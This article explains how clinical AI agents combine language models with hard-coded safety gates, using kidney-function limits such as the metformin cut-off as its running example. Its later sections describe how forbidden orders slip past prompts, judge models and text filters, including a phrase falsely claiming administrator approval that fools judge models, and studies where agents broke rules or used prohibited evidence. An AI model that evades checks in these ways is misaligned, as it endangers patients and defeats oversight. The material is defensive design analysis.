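# Combining language models with hard-coded safety rules in clinical agents

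## Clinical agents, language models and fixed safety rules

A clinical agent is software in which a language model reads a patient's data and proposes or takes actions, such as ordering a blood test or writing a prescription. The model generates text by sampling likely continuations, so the same request can produce different answers. Developers who need a limit to hold every time therefore put it in ordinary program code outside the model, which checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Clinical agents are recent, but hospitals have checked prescriptions against fixed rules for decades.

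In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has rising blood sugar, and her doctor asks the agent to review her treatment. The agent requests her medication list, laboratory results and last few clinic notes. Her kidney function was 52 in a note from eleven months ago but 27 in a blood test from Tuesday. The model bases its plan on the older figure and submits an order for metformin, a common diabetes drug, at 500 mg twice a day. Before the order reaches her record, a separate piece of code, the gate, intercepts it and looks up the newest kidney result for itself. Because 27 is below the limit of 30 in its metformin rule, the gate stops the order, however well the model argued for it, and returns the reason. The agent can then propose a different drug or pass the decision to the doctor, which is called a handoff.

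A rule here is a fixed condition in code that gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same. The metformin rule is a hard rule, which the agent can never override, although some designs let an authorised clinician do so. A soft rule would have shown a warning or asked for a reason, then let the order proceed. An override is a person's recorded decision to go ahead despite a rule. A false block is an error that stops a clinically justified order, and a false permit is an error that lets through an order the rule exists to stop. When a gate cannot complete its check, for instance because the laboratory system is down, a fail-closed gate stops the order and a fail-open gate lets it pass.

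### How a language model produces an order

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

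where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose that "metformin" scores two points higher than "linagliptin", another diabetes drug. At a temperature of 1 the model will write "metformin" about 7 times as often, and at 0.7 about 17 times as often. As the temperature approaches zero the favourite wins practically every time.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never order metformin when eGFR is below 30", shifts these probabilities, often by a lot, but doesn't set any of them to zero. If a model followed the instruction 999 times in 1,000, a hospital would still expect about ten violations in 10,000 orders where the instruction applied.

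In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this randomness changes an agent's orders. They ran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a test in which an agent works with a simulated record system, five times each with identical inputs. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks, and the five runs disagreed on all 43. On 26 of these it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and on 28 it changed a coded value, a dose or the substance to test for. At temperature 0.05 the runs still disagreed on 11 of 21 tasks. Some of the differences were mechanical, such as sending an order to an address that the record server would reject. The other model, Qwen3-4B, never changed the clinical content. Both models are small and ran in compressed form, so these rates are a poor guide to the best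 systems.

Larger models are also inconsistent. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks built from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt but only 28% consistently across three attempts. Setting the temperature to zero helps. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this made output exactly reproducible on their own equipment, though reproducible output can still be wrong. They also cite earlier work in which models varied even when configured to be deterministic, partly because of rounding in the arithmetic.

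A language model can change a hospital's systems only by issuing a tool call, a structured request to other software that names a function and fills in fields such as the patient, drug, dose and frequency. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model works from. Most requests go to the electronic health record, the digital chart that holds a patient's diagnoses, results, notes and medications. Clinicians enter orders on screen through computerised order entry, which replaced handwritten orders, while agents usually use a programming interface. In *PhysicianBench* this interface follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the major record vendors support. One type of FHIR request reads a laboratory result and another creates a medication order. The tasks needed 27 tool calls on average. In one common failure, the model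 wrote the correct action in its note but never issued the call to create the order. A gate that checks tool calls cannot catch this failure because there is no call to check.

### Kidney function and two kinds of drug risk

Many of the limits that designers want to hard-code concern the kidneys, which filter waste and excess water out of the blood. The glomerular filtration rate is how fast they filter, in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Measuring it directly is slow and complex, so laboratories estimate it, usually from creatinine, a waste product of muscle and dietary protein that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The American Kidney Fund's *Blood test* page explains that a formula combines the blood result with the patient's age and sex to give the estimated rate, or eGFR.

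The National Kidney Foundation's *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR)* lists a normal adult value of 90 or more, though the average falls from 116 for people in their twenties to 75 for those aged 70 and over. A value between 15 and 59 may mean kidney disease, and one below 15 may mean kidney failure. Unusual muscle mass, pregnancy, cirrhosis and some medicines distort the estimate. The 27 in the example is therefore approximate, but a rule with its limit at 30 treats it as exact.

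Weak kidneys make drugs dangerous in two ways. The first is that some drugs are nephrotoxic, meaning they damage the kidney. According to *Ten tips on how to reduce iatrogenic acute kidney injury*, aminoglycoside antibiotics injure kidney cells directly, while penicillin-type antibiotics and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs, such as ibuprofen) can inflame the tissue around the kidney's tubules. Combinations can do more harm, as with the antibiotics vancomycin and piperacillin–tazobactam. Patients with advanced chronic kidney disease are in the most danger from nephrotoxic drugs, yet *Novel Insights into Diabetic Kidney Disease* gives an estimate that 18–20% of them receive one each year.

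Other drugs don't particularly harm the kidneys but leave the body through them, so they accumulate when the kidneys filter slowly. Metformin is the standard example. The fear is that it will build up and cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of lactic acid in the blood.

A rule written for one of these risks does not cover the other. "No nephrotoxic drugs below an eGFR of 30" would let the metformin order through, because metformin is not nephrotoxic, and a metformin rule would not affect an ibuprofen order. For a drug that accumulates, the decision depends mainly on how much filtering capacity is left, and a smaller dose is often the right choice. A nephrotoxic drug can injure the kidneys even when eGFR is still normal, so the decision also depends on what else the patient is taking and whether a safer alternative exists. *KDIGO 2024 clinical practice guideline on evaluation and management*,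 a primer for pharmacists on an international kidney guideline, says that some nephrotoxic drugs may need to continue, with careful monitoring. A flat prohibition would be wrong for patients who need them. Some drugs, including vancomycin, carry both risks and need both kinds of rule.

### What "deterministic" promises

Engineers call a rule deterministic when the same inputs always produce the same verdict. Testers can try such a rule on thousands of cases and know that it will behave identically in use, and investigators can replay its decision after an incident. But a deterministic rule can still be medically wrong, as the history of metformin shows.

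When metformin went on sale in the US in the mid-1990s, its label warned against use in men with blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more and in women with 1.4 or more. In *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, an interview published by the US kidney research institute NIDDK, the physician Blake Cameron attributes this warning to "guilt by association" with a related drug, phenformin, which had caused fatal lactic acidosis and left the market in 1977. Clinicians suspected for years that the limit was too strict. In April 2016 the US medicines regulator, the FDA (2016), agreed that patients with mildly reduced kidney function, and some with moderately reduced function, could take metformin safely. It also replaced creatinine with estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) as the measure of kidney function. The revised label rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting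 it between 30 and 45. Patients already taking it may continue if their eGFR falls below 45 and the benefits justify it.

If a hospital had coded the old limit as a hard rule, it would have refused metformin to a 30-year-old man with a creatinine of exactly 1.5. His eGFR is about 64 by the formula in common use today, which is within the revised limits. Cameron cites an estimate that the new guidance made about a million more people eligible for the drug. Cameron's team also found 22% fewer deaths among patients with diabetes and moderate kidney disease who took metformin than among those who did not, though Cameron describes the underlying studies as fairly poor. If even part of that difference is real, the old rule did harm even when it was applied correctly.

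Determinism also doesn't guarantee that the inputs are right. If the gate had used the eleven-month-old value of 52 instead of 27, it would have approved the order just as reliably as it blocked it.

### Rules before agents

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts or advice based on patient data. *Harnessing the power of clinical decision support systems* traces it to the 1970s and to rule-based programs such as MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antibiotics by applying if-then statements from medical experts. In the 1990s and 2000s, developers connected such systems to electronic records so that the rules could use a patient's actual results. One use was adjusting drug doses for kidney function. In a hospital trial, *Guided medication dosing for inpatients with renal insufficiency*, software calculated an adjusted dose or frequency for 14,440 of 97,151 orders,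 and researchers compared periods when prescribers saw the adjustments with periods when they did not. Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, count rule-based decision support among the most mature and widely adopted uses of artificial intelligence in medicine.

*The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* (Steele, Eisert and colleagues, 2005), a study from Denver, tested such rules on orders placed by humans. The rules compared each new prescription with the patient's laboratory results and covered five drug-related problems: low potassium, high potassium, kidney damage, low platelet counts and liver damage. For 17 weeks in 2002, they ran in a primary care clinic without showing alerts, to record what prescribers did unprompted. For the next 21 weeks, prescribers saw an alert if a relevant result was abnormal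 or missing. They could change the order, cancel it, request a test, or click "Continue".

In the second period, the rules ran 9,274 times and produced an alert 1,093 times. When the alert concerned an abnormal result, prescribers abandoned 10.9% of the orders, compared with 5.6% during the silent period (p = 0.03). Across all alerts, they ordered the relevant laboratory test 51% of the time, up from 39%. A review of 163 charts found probable or definite drug harm in 10.3% of cases before the alerts and 4.3% after. With only 14 cases of harm in total, that difference could easily be due to chance (the paper gives two p-values for it, 0.23 and 0.35). In a commentary on the study, *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, Davis (2005) judged that the study had shown "little or no direct clinical benefit to patients" and noted that a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes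 at the clinic over the same months.

The alerts changed behaviour modestly. They were all soft rules, and prescribers went ahead with 91.7% of the orders that triggered an alert. Steele and colleagues suggest that prescribers may have judged the drug's benefit to outweigh its risk, and suspect that some cut-offs, which followed the laboratory's ordinary reference ranges, were too sensitive. Hard versions of the same rules would have blocked all of those orders, including the well-judged ones.

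Since then, software has begun to draft the orders themselves. In February 2026 the medical-record vendor Oracle (2026) announced that its agent, which listens to the conversation during an appointment, could draft prescriptions and test orders for the physician to review and approve. Healthcare Dive reported that Oracle's competitor Epic has a tool that can suggest orders from the same kind of conversation. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides such systems into five levels: information only, advice, actions that a human confirms case by case, actions within set bounds that nobody confirms case by case, and adaptive management by the system itself. The Denver alerts were advice, the second level, while Oracle's drafts, as the company describes them, belong to the third. From the fourth level on, there may be nobody at the screen to read a warning,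 so a soft rule loses most of its value.

### The division of labour

In the hybrid design, the language model does the work that rules do badly. It reads free-text notes, picks out what matters, proposes an action and explains it. Code enforces the few limits that must hold whatever the model proposes, and the model must have no means of overriding them. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) gives two examples: no potassium prescription when blood potassium is above 5.5 mEq/L, and no nephrotoxic drugs when eGFR is below 30. Clinicians confirm moderate-risk steps, such as adjusting a medication, and make high-risk decisions themselves, such as starting drugs that suppress the immune system. The paper is a narrative review that proposes this design and reports no trial of it.

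Some designs give the rules a larger role. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built MedDEx, a system in which the model extracts facts from the record, code applies the treatment guideline to reach a decision, and the model then writes up the plan. On one set of guideline cases, a small model reached the right conclusion 83% of the time when it applied the guideline itself and 96% of the time when code applied it. On another set, the rules improved on the best alternative by less than half a percentage point, because the guideline often left several options open and the model still had to choose among them.

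The lung cancer cases in the same study were harder. The code computed each tumour's stage using the same rules for every patient, but it could use only the evidence that the model had extracted from the record. MedDEx beat every other method on staging, yet with the best of three small models it got the exact stage right in only 32% of cases.

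## How language models behave at kidney-function thresholds

A gate would add little if a language model kept to every limit written in its prompt. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, where they asked four models to review the medication of 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease. When the prompt stated a limit, the models did better than a designer of gates might expect.

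### A benchmark at the edge of the guideline

The models had to spot missing drugs from three classes that protect the kidneys: SGLT2 inhibitors (diabetes drugs), finerenone, and RAS inhibitors (blood-pressure drugs that act on the renin–angiotensin hormone system). Seventy-five patients lacked at least one drug that the study's criteria called for, with 105 omissions in all. The other 25 were decoys with nothing missing. Each model reviewed every case three times at temperature 0, which produced 1,200 answers.

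The prompt included numerical limits for SGLT2 inhibitors and finerenone, such as an eGFR of at least 25 and a blood potassium of at most 4.8 for finerenone. Its only guidance on RAS inhibitors was that they suit patients with albumin, a blood protein, in the urine. The researchers then scored the answers against another rule, which they had invented for the test and not shown to the models: patients with an eGFR below 15 should still start a RAS inhibitor unless the record gave a reason against it. The international KDIGO guideline recommends starting RAS inhibitors only at an eGFR of 15 or above.

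| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found, limits stated in prompt (70) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| RAS inhibitor omissions found, eGFR 15 or above (15) | 100% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| RAS inhibitor omissions found, eGFR below 15 (20) | 55% | 10% | 85% | 10% |
| Decoys correctly left alone (25) | 92% | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| Cases where all three runs agreed (100) | 82% | 81% | 89% | 60% |
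| Cases with any reasoning defect (100) | 0% | 9% | 10% | 27% |
| Cases with a factual error about drugs (100) | 0% | 2% | 9% | 18% |

The models had low scores for patients with an eGFR below 15, but in all 48 cases where a model failed to suggest the drug, it gave a reason. GPT-5.4 suggested it for all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and for none of the nine who were, on the grounds that slowing kidney disease is no longer the aim once dialysis has begun. Gemini and DeepSeek also didn't suggest it for most of the patients not on dialysis, citing the risk of high potassium or sudden kidney injury. Yeh and colleagues regard neither policy as clearly wrong, so the low scores don't show that the models were unsafe. Without the 20 disputed cases, every model found at least 96% of the omissions.

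GPT-5.4 found none of the nine omissions in patients with an eGFR below 10 and 18 of the 27 in patients with an eGFR below 25. It missed the same nine in both groups, all in dialysis patients. The paper also describes the models' reluctance as graded, but GPT-5.4's results show a single yes-or-no policy about dialysis.

If a hospital has its own policy for such patients but doesn't state it in the prompt, it will get whatever policy the model applies. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Gemini could then change the treatment of a patient with an eGFR of 12 without anyone intending it. Writing the policy into the prompt would probably fix most of this, but may not fix all of it. Three models found all 70 omissions for which the prompt gave limits, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. Misses may also be more common in practice, because the scores use the majority answer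 from three runs and every test record was complete and tidy.

The factual errors included an invented cross-reaction with sulfonamide drugs. DeepSeek also said that KDIGO recommends stopping RAS inhibitors when dialysis begins, but the guideline contains no such recommendation. GPT-5.4's perfect record on reasoning should be treated with some caution because GPT-5.4 also drafted the scores, although a kidney specialist made every final decision. A gate would catch few of these errors because it checks the order, not the explanation, and it would miss every omission.

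### Why a written limit usually works

A hard-coded gate compares the patient's kidney-function value with the threshold as a fixed step. A language model has no such step unless it calls a tool that performs the comparison, and an instruction to apply the threshold is only one of many influences on its token scores.

In an invented, much simplified case, the model must write either "metformin" or one other drug. The patient's notes put metformin 3 points ahead, and the instruction against it lowers its score by 8, leaving it 5 points behind. At a temperature of 1, the model would still write it in about 0.7% of runs. Another patient has had years of good control on metformin and bad reactions to the alternatives, so the notes put it 6 points ahead. The same instruction now leaves it only 2 points behind, and the model writes it in about 12% of runs. Real instructions don't subtract a fixed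 amount, but a compliance rate measured on ordinary patients may still be far too optimistic for patients whose records strongly favour the forbidden drug.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answers when a patient's details change. Its 467 multiple-choice questions include pairs in which one altered fact, such as age or kidney function, decides whether a drug-safety rule applies. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary questions and 45.1% on the altered ones. Accuracy was 51.5% on altered questions about kidney or dose thresholds.

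One question concerned a 73-year-old man with a creatinine clearance of 52 mL/min (another estimate of kidney function, which many drug labels use). The relevant rule reduces the dose of the painkiller tramadol only when clearance is below 30. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the clearance of 52 and correctly concluded that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose. It still chose tramadol, reasoning that the drug can accumulate in patients with weak kidneys. This pattern was common. When a warning no longer applied and a model answered incorrectly, its explanation mentioned the changed fact 85.6% of the time.

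The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 69.9% of the altered questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 48.3% of the pairs. The models had to recall the tramadol rule, so these scores partly measure memory and would probably rise if the prompt stated each rule.

Most models erred towards caution. They averaged 57.7% when the altered fact brought a rule into force and 37.1% when it lifted one, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the second kind of case. A gate can't correct needless caution, because an order that lowers the man's tramadol dose for no reason still falls within the limits.

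### What temperature zero does and doesn't fix

At temperature 0, the model always picks the top-scoring answer, so in the metformin example it would avoid the drug for both patients. But if a third patient's notes favoured metformin by 9 points, the model would write metformin every time.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Language models usually run at lower precision, where the rounding is coarser. A server with many users processes their requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order of additions. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer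 then builds on that token.

Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical output at temperature 0 when their equipment handled one request at a time. They repeated the test with other traffic on the server, sending each request 20 times, and the wording varied in four of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings. They compared only wording in this test, not orders, so the differences may have been clinically trivial.

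In the kidney benchmark, the differences between runs were substantive. Yeh and colleagues counted two runs as agreeing only if they identified the same missing drug classes. By that measure, DeepSeek R1 gave three different answers to five of the 100 cases. DeepSeek writes out long intermediate reasoning, which may let small differences grow, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Doses that no single threshold can settle

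Errors can be much larger when a kidney decision requires a calculated dose. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three invented cases to six freely available chatbots between July and September 2025. The first patient was a 25-year-old woman with sudden kidney failure who needed the antibiotic cefepime. The second was an 11-year-old boy who needed the same drug while on continuous dialysis after a bone marrow transplant. The third was a two-year-old girl on unusually intensive dialysis who needed another antibiotic, meropenem. Specialists had agreed on reference doses from the literature beforehand.

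Six investigators each entered all three cases into every chatbot. Each also entered the cases three times into one of the chatbots, to measure how much the recommended daily dose varied. The table shows this variation as a percentage of the lowest dose, so 100% means the highest dose was twice the lowest.

| Chatbot and model | Agreement with reference doses | Average variation between repeats |
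|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence (version undisclosed) | 94% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot (version undisclosed) | 69% | 126% |
| Claude (listed as "3.5 Sonnet 4") | 69% | 108% |
| Perplexity (Sonar, based on Llama 3.3) | 69% | 263% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 50% | 469% |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 28% | 248% |

The largest variation was 1,000%, an elevenfold difference in daily dose for the same patient. Claude sometimes declined to give a dose, and its variation figure excludes those cases.

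In one answer about the two-year-old, Claude calculated the dialysis clearance correctly but then recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day, when the reference range for a 10 kg child was 800–1,200 mg. It also gave the hourly dose per kilogram as ten times its true value. A hurried reader could easily trust the answer because the equations earlier in it were correct.

A rule with only a maximum dose would let that order through, because the dose was too low. Adding a minimum would stop it, but someone would first have to set a range for a toddler on intensive dialysis, with little evidence to go on. An eGFR limit wouldn't settle the adult's dose either. Her creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL converts to an eGFR of about 21, but she had passed no urine for 24 hours, so her true filtration was probably close to zero.

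The study tested free products from 2025, and its three invented cases can't give a general error rate. It is better evidence of how widely a model's doses can vary than of how well current models calculate them.

### Agents that place orders

*PhysicianBench*, the test built from real specialist consultations, comes closer to the work of a clinical agent because the model must find the data and create the orders itself. Liu and colleagues report completion rates of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 26 prescribing tasks. On the eight kidney and urology tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 29% and three Claude models each scored 33%, a difference of one attempt in 24. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so an agent may do much of a task correctly and still fail it.

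Of the checkpoints that GPT-5.5 failed, 43% concerned clinical reasoning, 28% documentation, 19% orders and other actions, and 10% finding data. Liu and colleagues do not count unsafe failures separately, so the share that concerns safety is unknown. They found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, they left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

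In one case, a 69-year-old woman's adrenal glands were underactive because they lacked the hormonal signal from the pituitary gland. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly attributed this to failure of the glands themselves and recommended fludrocortisone, which she did not need and which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. A rule against fludrocortisone in her condition would have required the type of adrenal failure as an input, but the diagnosis code in her record was "unspecified".

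*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) logs every tool call so that reviewers can check which evidence an agent used. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue ran 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases and found that up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case authors had explicitly prohibited.

The *PhysicianBench* scores are already somewhat dated. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues' leaderboard listed no model newer than GPT-5.5. A later abstract covers 13 models instead of 12, but the best overall result is still 46%.

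### What a rule adds as models improve

Newer models make fewer medical errors. In difficult health conversations, OpenAI measured inaccuracy rates of 15.8% for GPT-4o, 12.9% for o3 and 1.6% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had released all three models by 2025.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark of diagnostic safety, tests more recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 71.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 69.2 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8, compared with 60.9 for the older GPT-5.2. Most of the visible gain was in false alarms. The six best models escalated 27–29% of harmless cases, down from 40% for GPT-5.2, but they missed 1.9–2.5% of serious ones, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2. AI models, including some that the benchmark ranks, wrote the answer key, and the benchmark doesn't test drug limits. None of the kidney studies above includes these newer models.

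The case for a gate weakens as models make fewer errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent proposes 10,000 metformin orders a year and 1% of them break the limit. The gate stops those 100, but it also wrongly stops about 20 sound orders because of faulty data or a badly drawn rule. If a better model breaks the limit only once in 10,000 orders, the gate stops one bad order and still stops about 20 sound ones, so nearly all of its blocks are mistakes. Whether it is still worth having depends on how much harm the bad order would do and how easily a clinician can release the other 20. It may well be worth keeping if the limit guards against a fatal error, but probably not if the error would be mild.

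Showing that a model has a low error rate also takes many tests. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it breaks a limit less than once in 10,000 times therefore takes about 30,000 tests without an error, and each new version has to be tested again. Yeh and colleagues note that suppliers can change the model behind the names "Grok 4.1 Fast" and "DeepSeek R1" without notice. The comparison in a hard-coded metformin rule, by contrast, needs only a handful of tests, such as a missing result and values just below, at and just above 30.

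*Aletheia* (2026) makes this argument for a diagnostic assistant that runs offline. Its designers used code to refuse dosing questions so that the rule would still work if the model changed and an auditor could test it. The code checks the clinician's question for words that suggest dosing before the model receives it. It handled all 21 test questions correctly, but with so few questions, a true error rate of 13% could produce the same result. Unusual wording might also get past a word filter. A rule that reads the drug and dose fields of a structured order doesn't have that weakness.

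Code can also catch errors that several models share. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), one patient was taking an NSAID, a diuretic and a RAS inhibitor, a combination that can cause sudden kidney failure. None of the three models tested connected the drug list to the kidney injury and then to the slower clearance of other drugs, so asking one model to check another's work would not have helped. A short rule that checks the list for all three drug classes would flag the combination every time, but only if someone had thought to write it.

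## Checking an order before it reaches the record

Even a correct rule doesn't protect patients if the model can bypass it. A designer who wants to keep metformin from patients with an eGFR below 30 could put that limit in the prompt, in a second model that checks the first model's output, in a filter on the finished text, in a calculator that the model may call, or in a check that can block the order itself.

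| Where the limit sits | What it works on | How a forbidden order can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model's choice of words | The model doesn't follow the instruction |
| Second model | The proposed action or answer | The second model misjudges it |
| Filter on finished text | The words of the answer | The wording isn't on the filter's list, or the agent has already placed the order |
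| Optional calculator | Numbers that the model supplies | The model skips it, enters the wrong numbers or disregards the result |
| Gate | The order's fields and the patient's record | The order takes a route that the gate doesn't cover, or the rule or its data is wrong |

### Limits that the model can get past

*From Passive to Proactive* (Yu, He et al., 2025) describes a team of agents that interviews patients before they see a doctor. The prompts include instructions not to invent medical facts or ask leading questions, with examples of good and bad behaviour. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing outside the prompts enforces these instructions.

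How often such instructions fail depends heavily on the model. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three benchmarks, including MedAgentBench, with the rules written only in the prompt. The agents broke rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

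Some violations happen mainly because the agent lacks facts it needs to apply a rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five models as office assistants, and the models broke company policy in 95.3% of 300 risky runs. Adding the policy to the prompt cut this to 40.7%, but the models still lacked facts such as which documents only the personnel department may read. Similarly, a clinical agent that never retrieves Tuesday's blood test can't check the result against the metformin limit.

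A filter on the finished text at least runs every time. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype wound-care assistant that ends with such a filter, the SafetyVerifier. It replaces any answer containing a banned phrase, such as certain dosage instructions, with a safety alert. The model can't switch the filter off, but unusual wording can get past it, as with the word filter in *Aletheia*. A filter that catches "metformin 500 mg" would miss "she can go back to her old diabetes tablets". Medi-Gemma also matches words to risk levels, rating "crepitus" (a crackling from gas in the tissue) as critical risk and "pus" as high risk. Plain matching would also rate "no pus" as high risk.

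Medi-Gemma also runs some code before the model. When a clinician asks about one patient, the code looks up the latest visit and inserts the findings into the prompt, with an instruction to treat them as current. A similar step would probably have helped the 71-year-old woman, though the model could still ignore the instruction. For questions about groups of patients, the model writes a short program to run on the data table. The program's arithmetic is exact, but the model may have picked the wrong column or patients. The system also fills in missing measurements with 0.0, so an unmeasured wound is recorded with the same area as a healed one. Quadri and colleagues checked the design on representative workflows but did not report how often it makes errors or how often its safeguards fail.

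A text filter also has to determine whether a passage is an order. *MDIA* (2026), a diagnostic system, checks its output against a short table of dangerous combinations, such as NSAIDs in a patient with bleeding in the gut. When this check ran on every kind of output, the system's benchmark score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 cases. The developers then limited it to text that prescribes something, such as a discharge handout. A gate on tool calls avoids this problem because the name of the tool shows whether the agent is placing an order.

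A calculator gives the right answer for whatever numbers it receives, but the model decides whether to call it, which creatinine value to enter and what to do with the result. In the example, the model could enter the value from eleven months ago and get 52, which is correct for that value but useless now. Lu and colleagues made the code in MedDEx run every time, so the model can't skip the calculation. But the model still supplies the evidence, whereas a gate can fetch the blood result itself.

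### A second model as the judge

A designer can make a second model's verdict binding on the agent. The verdict is still a probabilistic judgement, but it can cover matters that fixed rules can't.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of check at the Charité hospital in Berlin, on agents that write radiology documents such as follow-up entries and drafts for cancer meetings. Six agents worked through 48 invented scenarios, 43 of which also had a version with a misleading statement in an outside document. With only the system's ordinary permission and input checks, 19.4% of runs put at least one serious error into the record. Adding 11 fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, and adding a judge model to the rules reduced it to 13.2%.

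The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. The further drop from the judge probably wasn't due to chance (0.7 to 6.3 points). The rules could confirm that a cited report was current and belonged to the right examination, but they couldn't detect that a plausible letter from another hospital named the wrong side of the body, because that requires reading the text. But the judge also tripled the number of blocks, from 196 to 595, and about two thirds of the blocks in both set-ups stopped correct actions. A larger judge model, tried with two of the agents, did no better.

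The wording of a request can also affect a judge model's decision. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) added a short phrase to requests claiming that an administrator had already approved them. This raised the rate of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points in eight of 11 judge models. A line in a clinical note such as "metformin approved by nephrology" might have the same effect, whether or not it was true. The metformin rule compares 27 with 30 and does not take such a claim as input.

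A strict judge can make an agent safer but less useful. In another of Ray's tests, a judge built on a small model cut successful attacks on an agent from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. *EchoMERIT* (2026), a design for an agent that interprets heart ultrasound, uses fixed checks instead of a judge model, on the grounds that a judge model would add random blind spots and delay. The fixed checks take less than a millisecond.

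A hospital can still use both, provided that the judge's approval can never release an order that a rule has rejected.

### The gate as a function

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function with three inputs:

g(tool, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}

In a clinical system, the tool is the action the agent requests, the arguments are fields such as the drug and dose, and the state is the patient's record at that moment. The function doesn't call a model or change any data. It also doesn't receive the model's reasons, so a persuasive argument can't change its result.

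The code around this function receives every tool call. In simplified form:

```
function handle_call(tool, args):
    if tool only reads data:
        return execute(tool, args)

    if tool is unknown or args are malformed:
        return reject("not a recognised action")

    state = look_up_record(args.patient)

    for each rule that applies to this tool and drug:
        verdict = rule(tool, args, state)
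        save verdict, args and state in the log
        if verdict is reject:
            return reject(verdict.reason)

    return execute(tool, args)
```

For the 71-year-old woman, the agent calls the tool that creates a medication order, with metformin, 500 mg and "twice a day" in the fields. This tool changes the record, so the code continues past the first test. The fields are valid, so the code queries the laboratory system and gets an eGFR of 27. The metformin rule compares this with its limit of 30 and returns "reject", with the reason "eGFR 27 on Tuesday, limit 30". The last line, which would have placed the order, never runs, and the agent receives the reason instead of a confirmation.

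Developers can write each rule by hand or state the policy in a logic language that a general-purpose engine evaluates, as in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). A check can also return more than a yes or no. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical work, has four verdicts: approve, revise, veto and escalate. It bases each verdict on a frozen, time-stamped copy of the data and a numbered version of the rules, so an investigator can later reproduce the decision.

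Some limits apply mainly to the result of an order. To catch the combination of an NSAID, a diuretic and a RAS inhibitor, for example, the gate has to check the medication list with the new drug added. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formally describes this process, in which a monitor suspends the call, works out the state the call would produce, and checks that state. If the state is acceptable, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor discards the projected state and returns the reason to the agent.

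Wu and Gong built a check of this kind for their office assistants. It copied a map of the company's people and documents, applied the proposed action to the copy and tested the result against seven conditions. The check caught 88% of violations, compared with 40% for a filter that could read only the visible content. The map held every fact needed to test the conditions, but few hospital records would be that complete.

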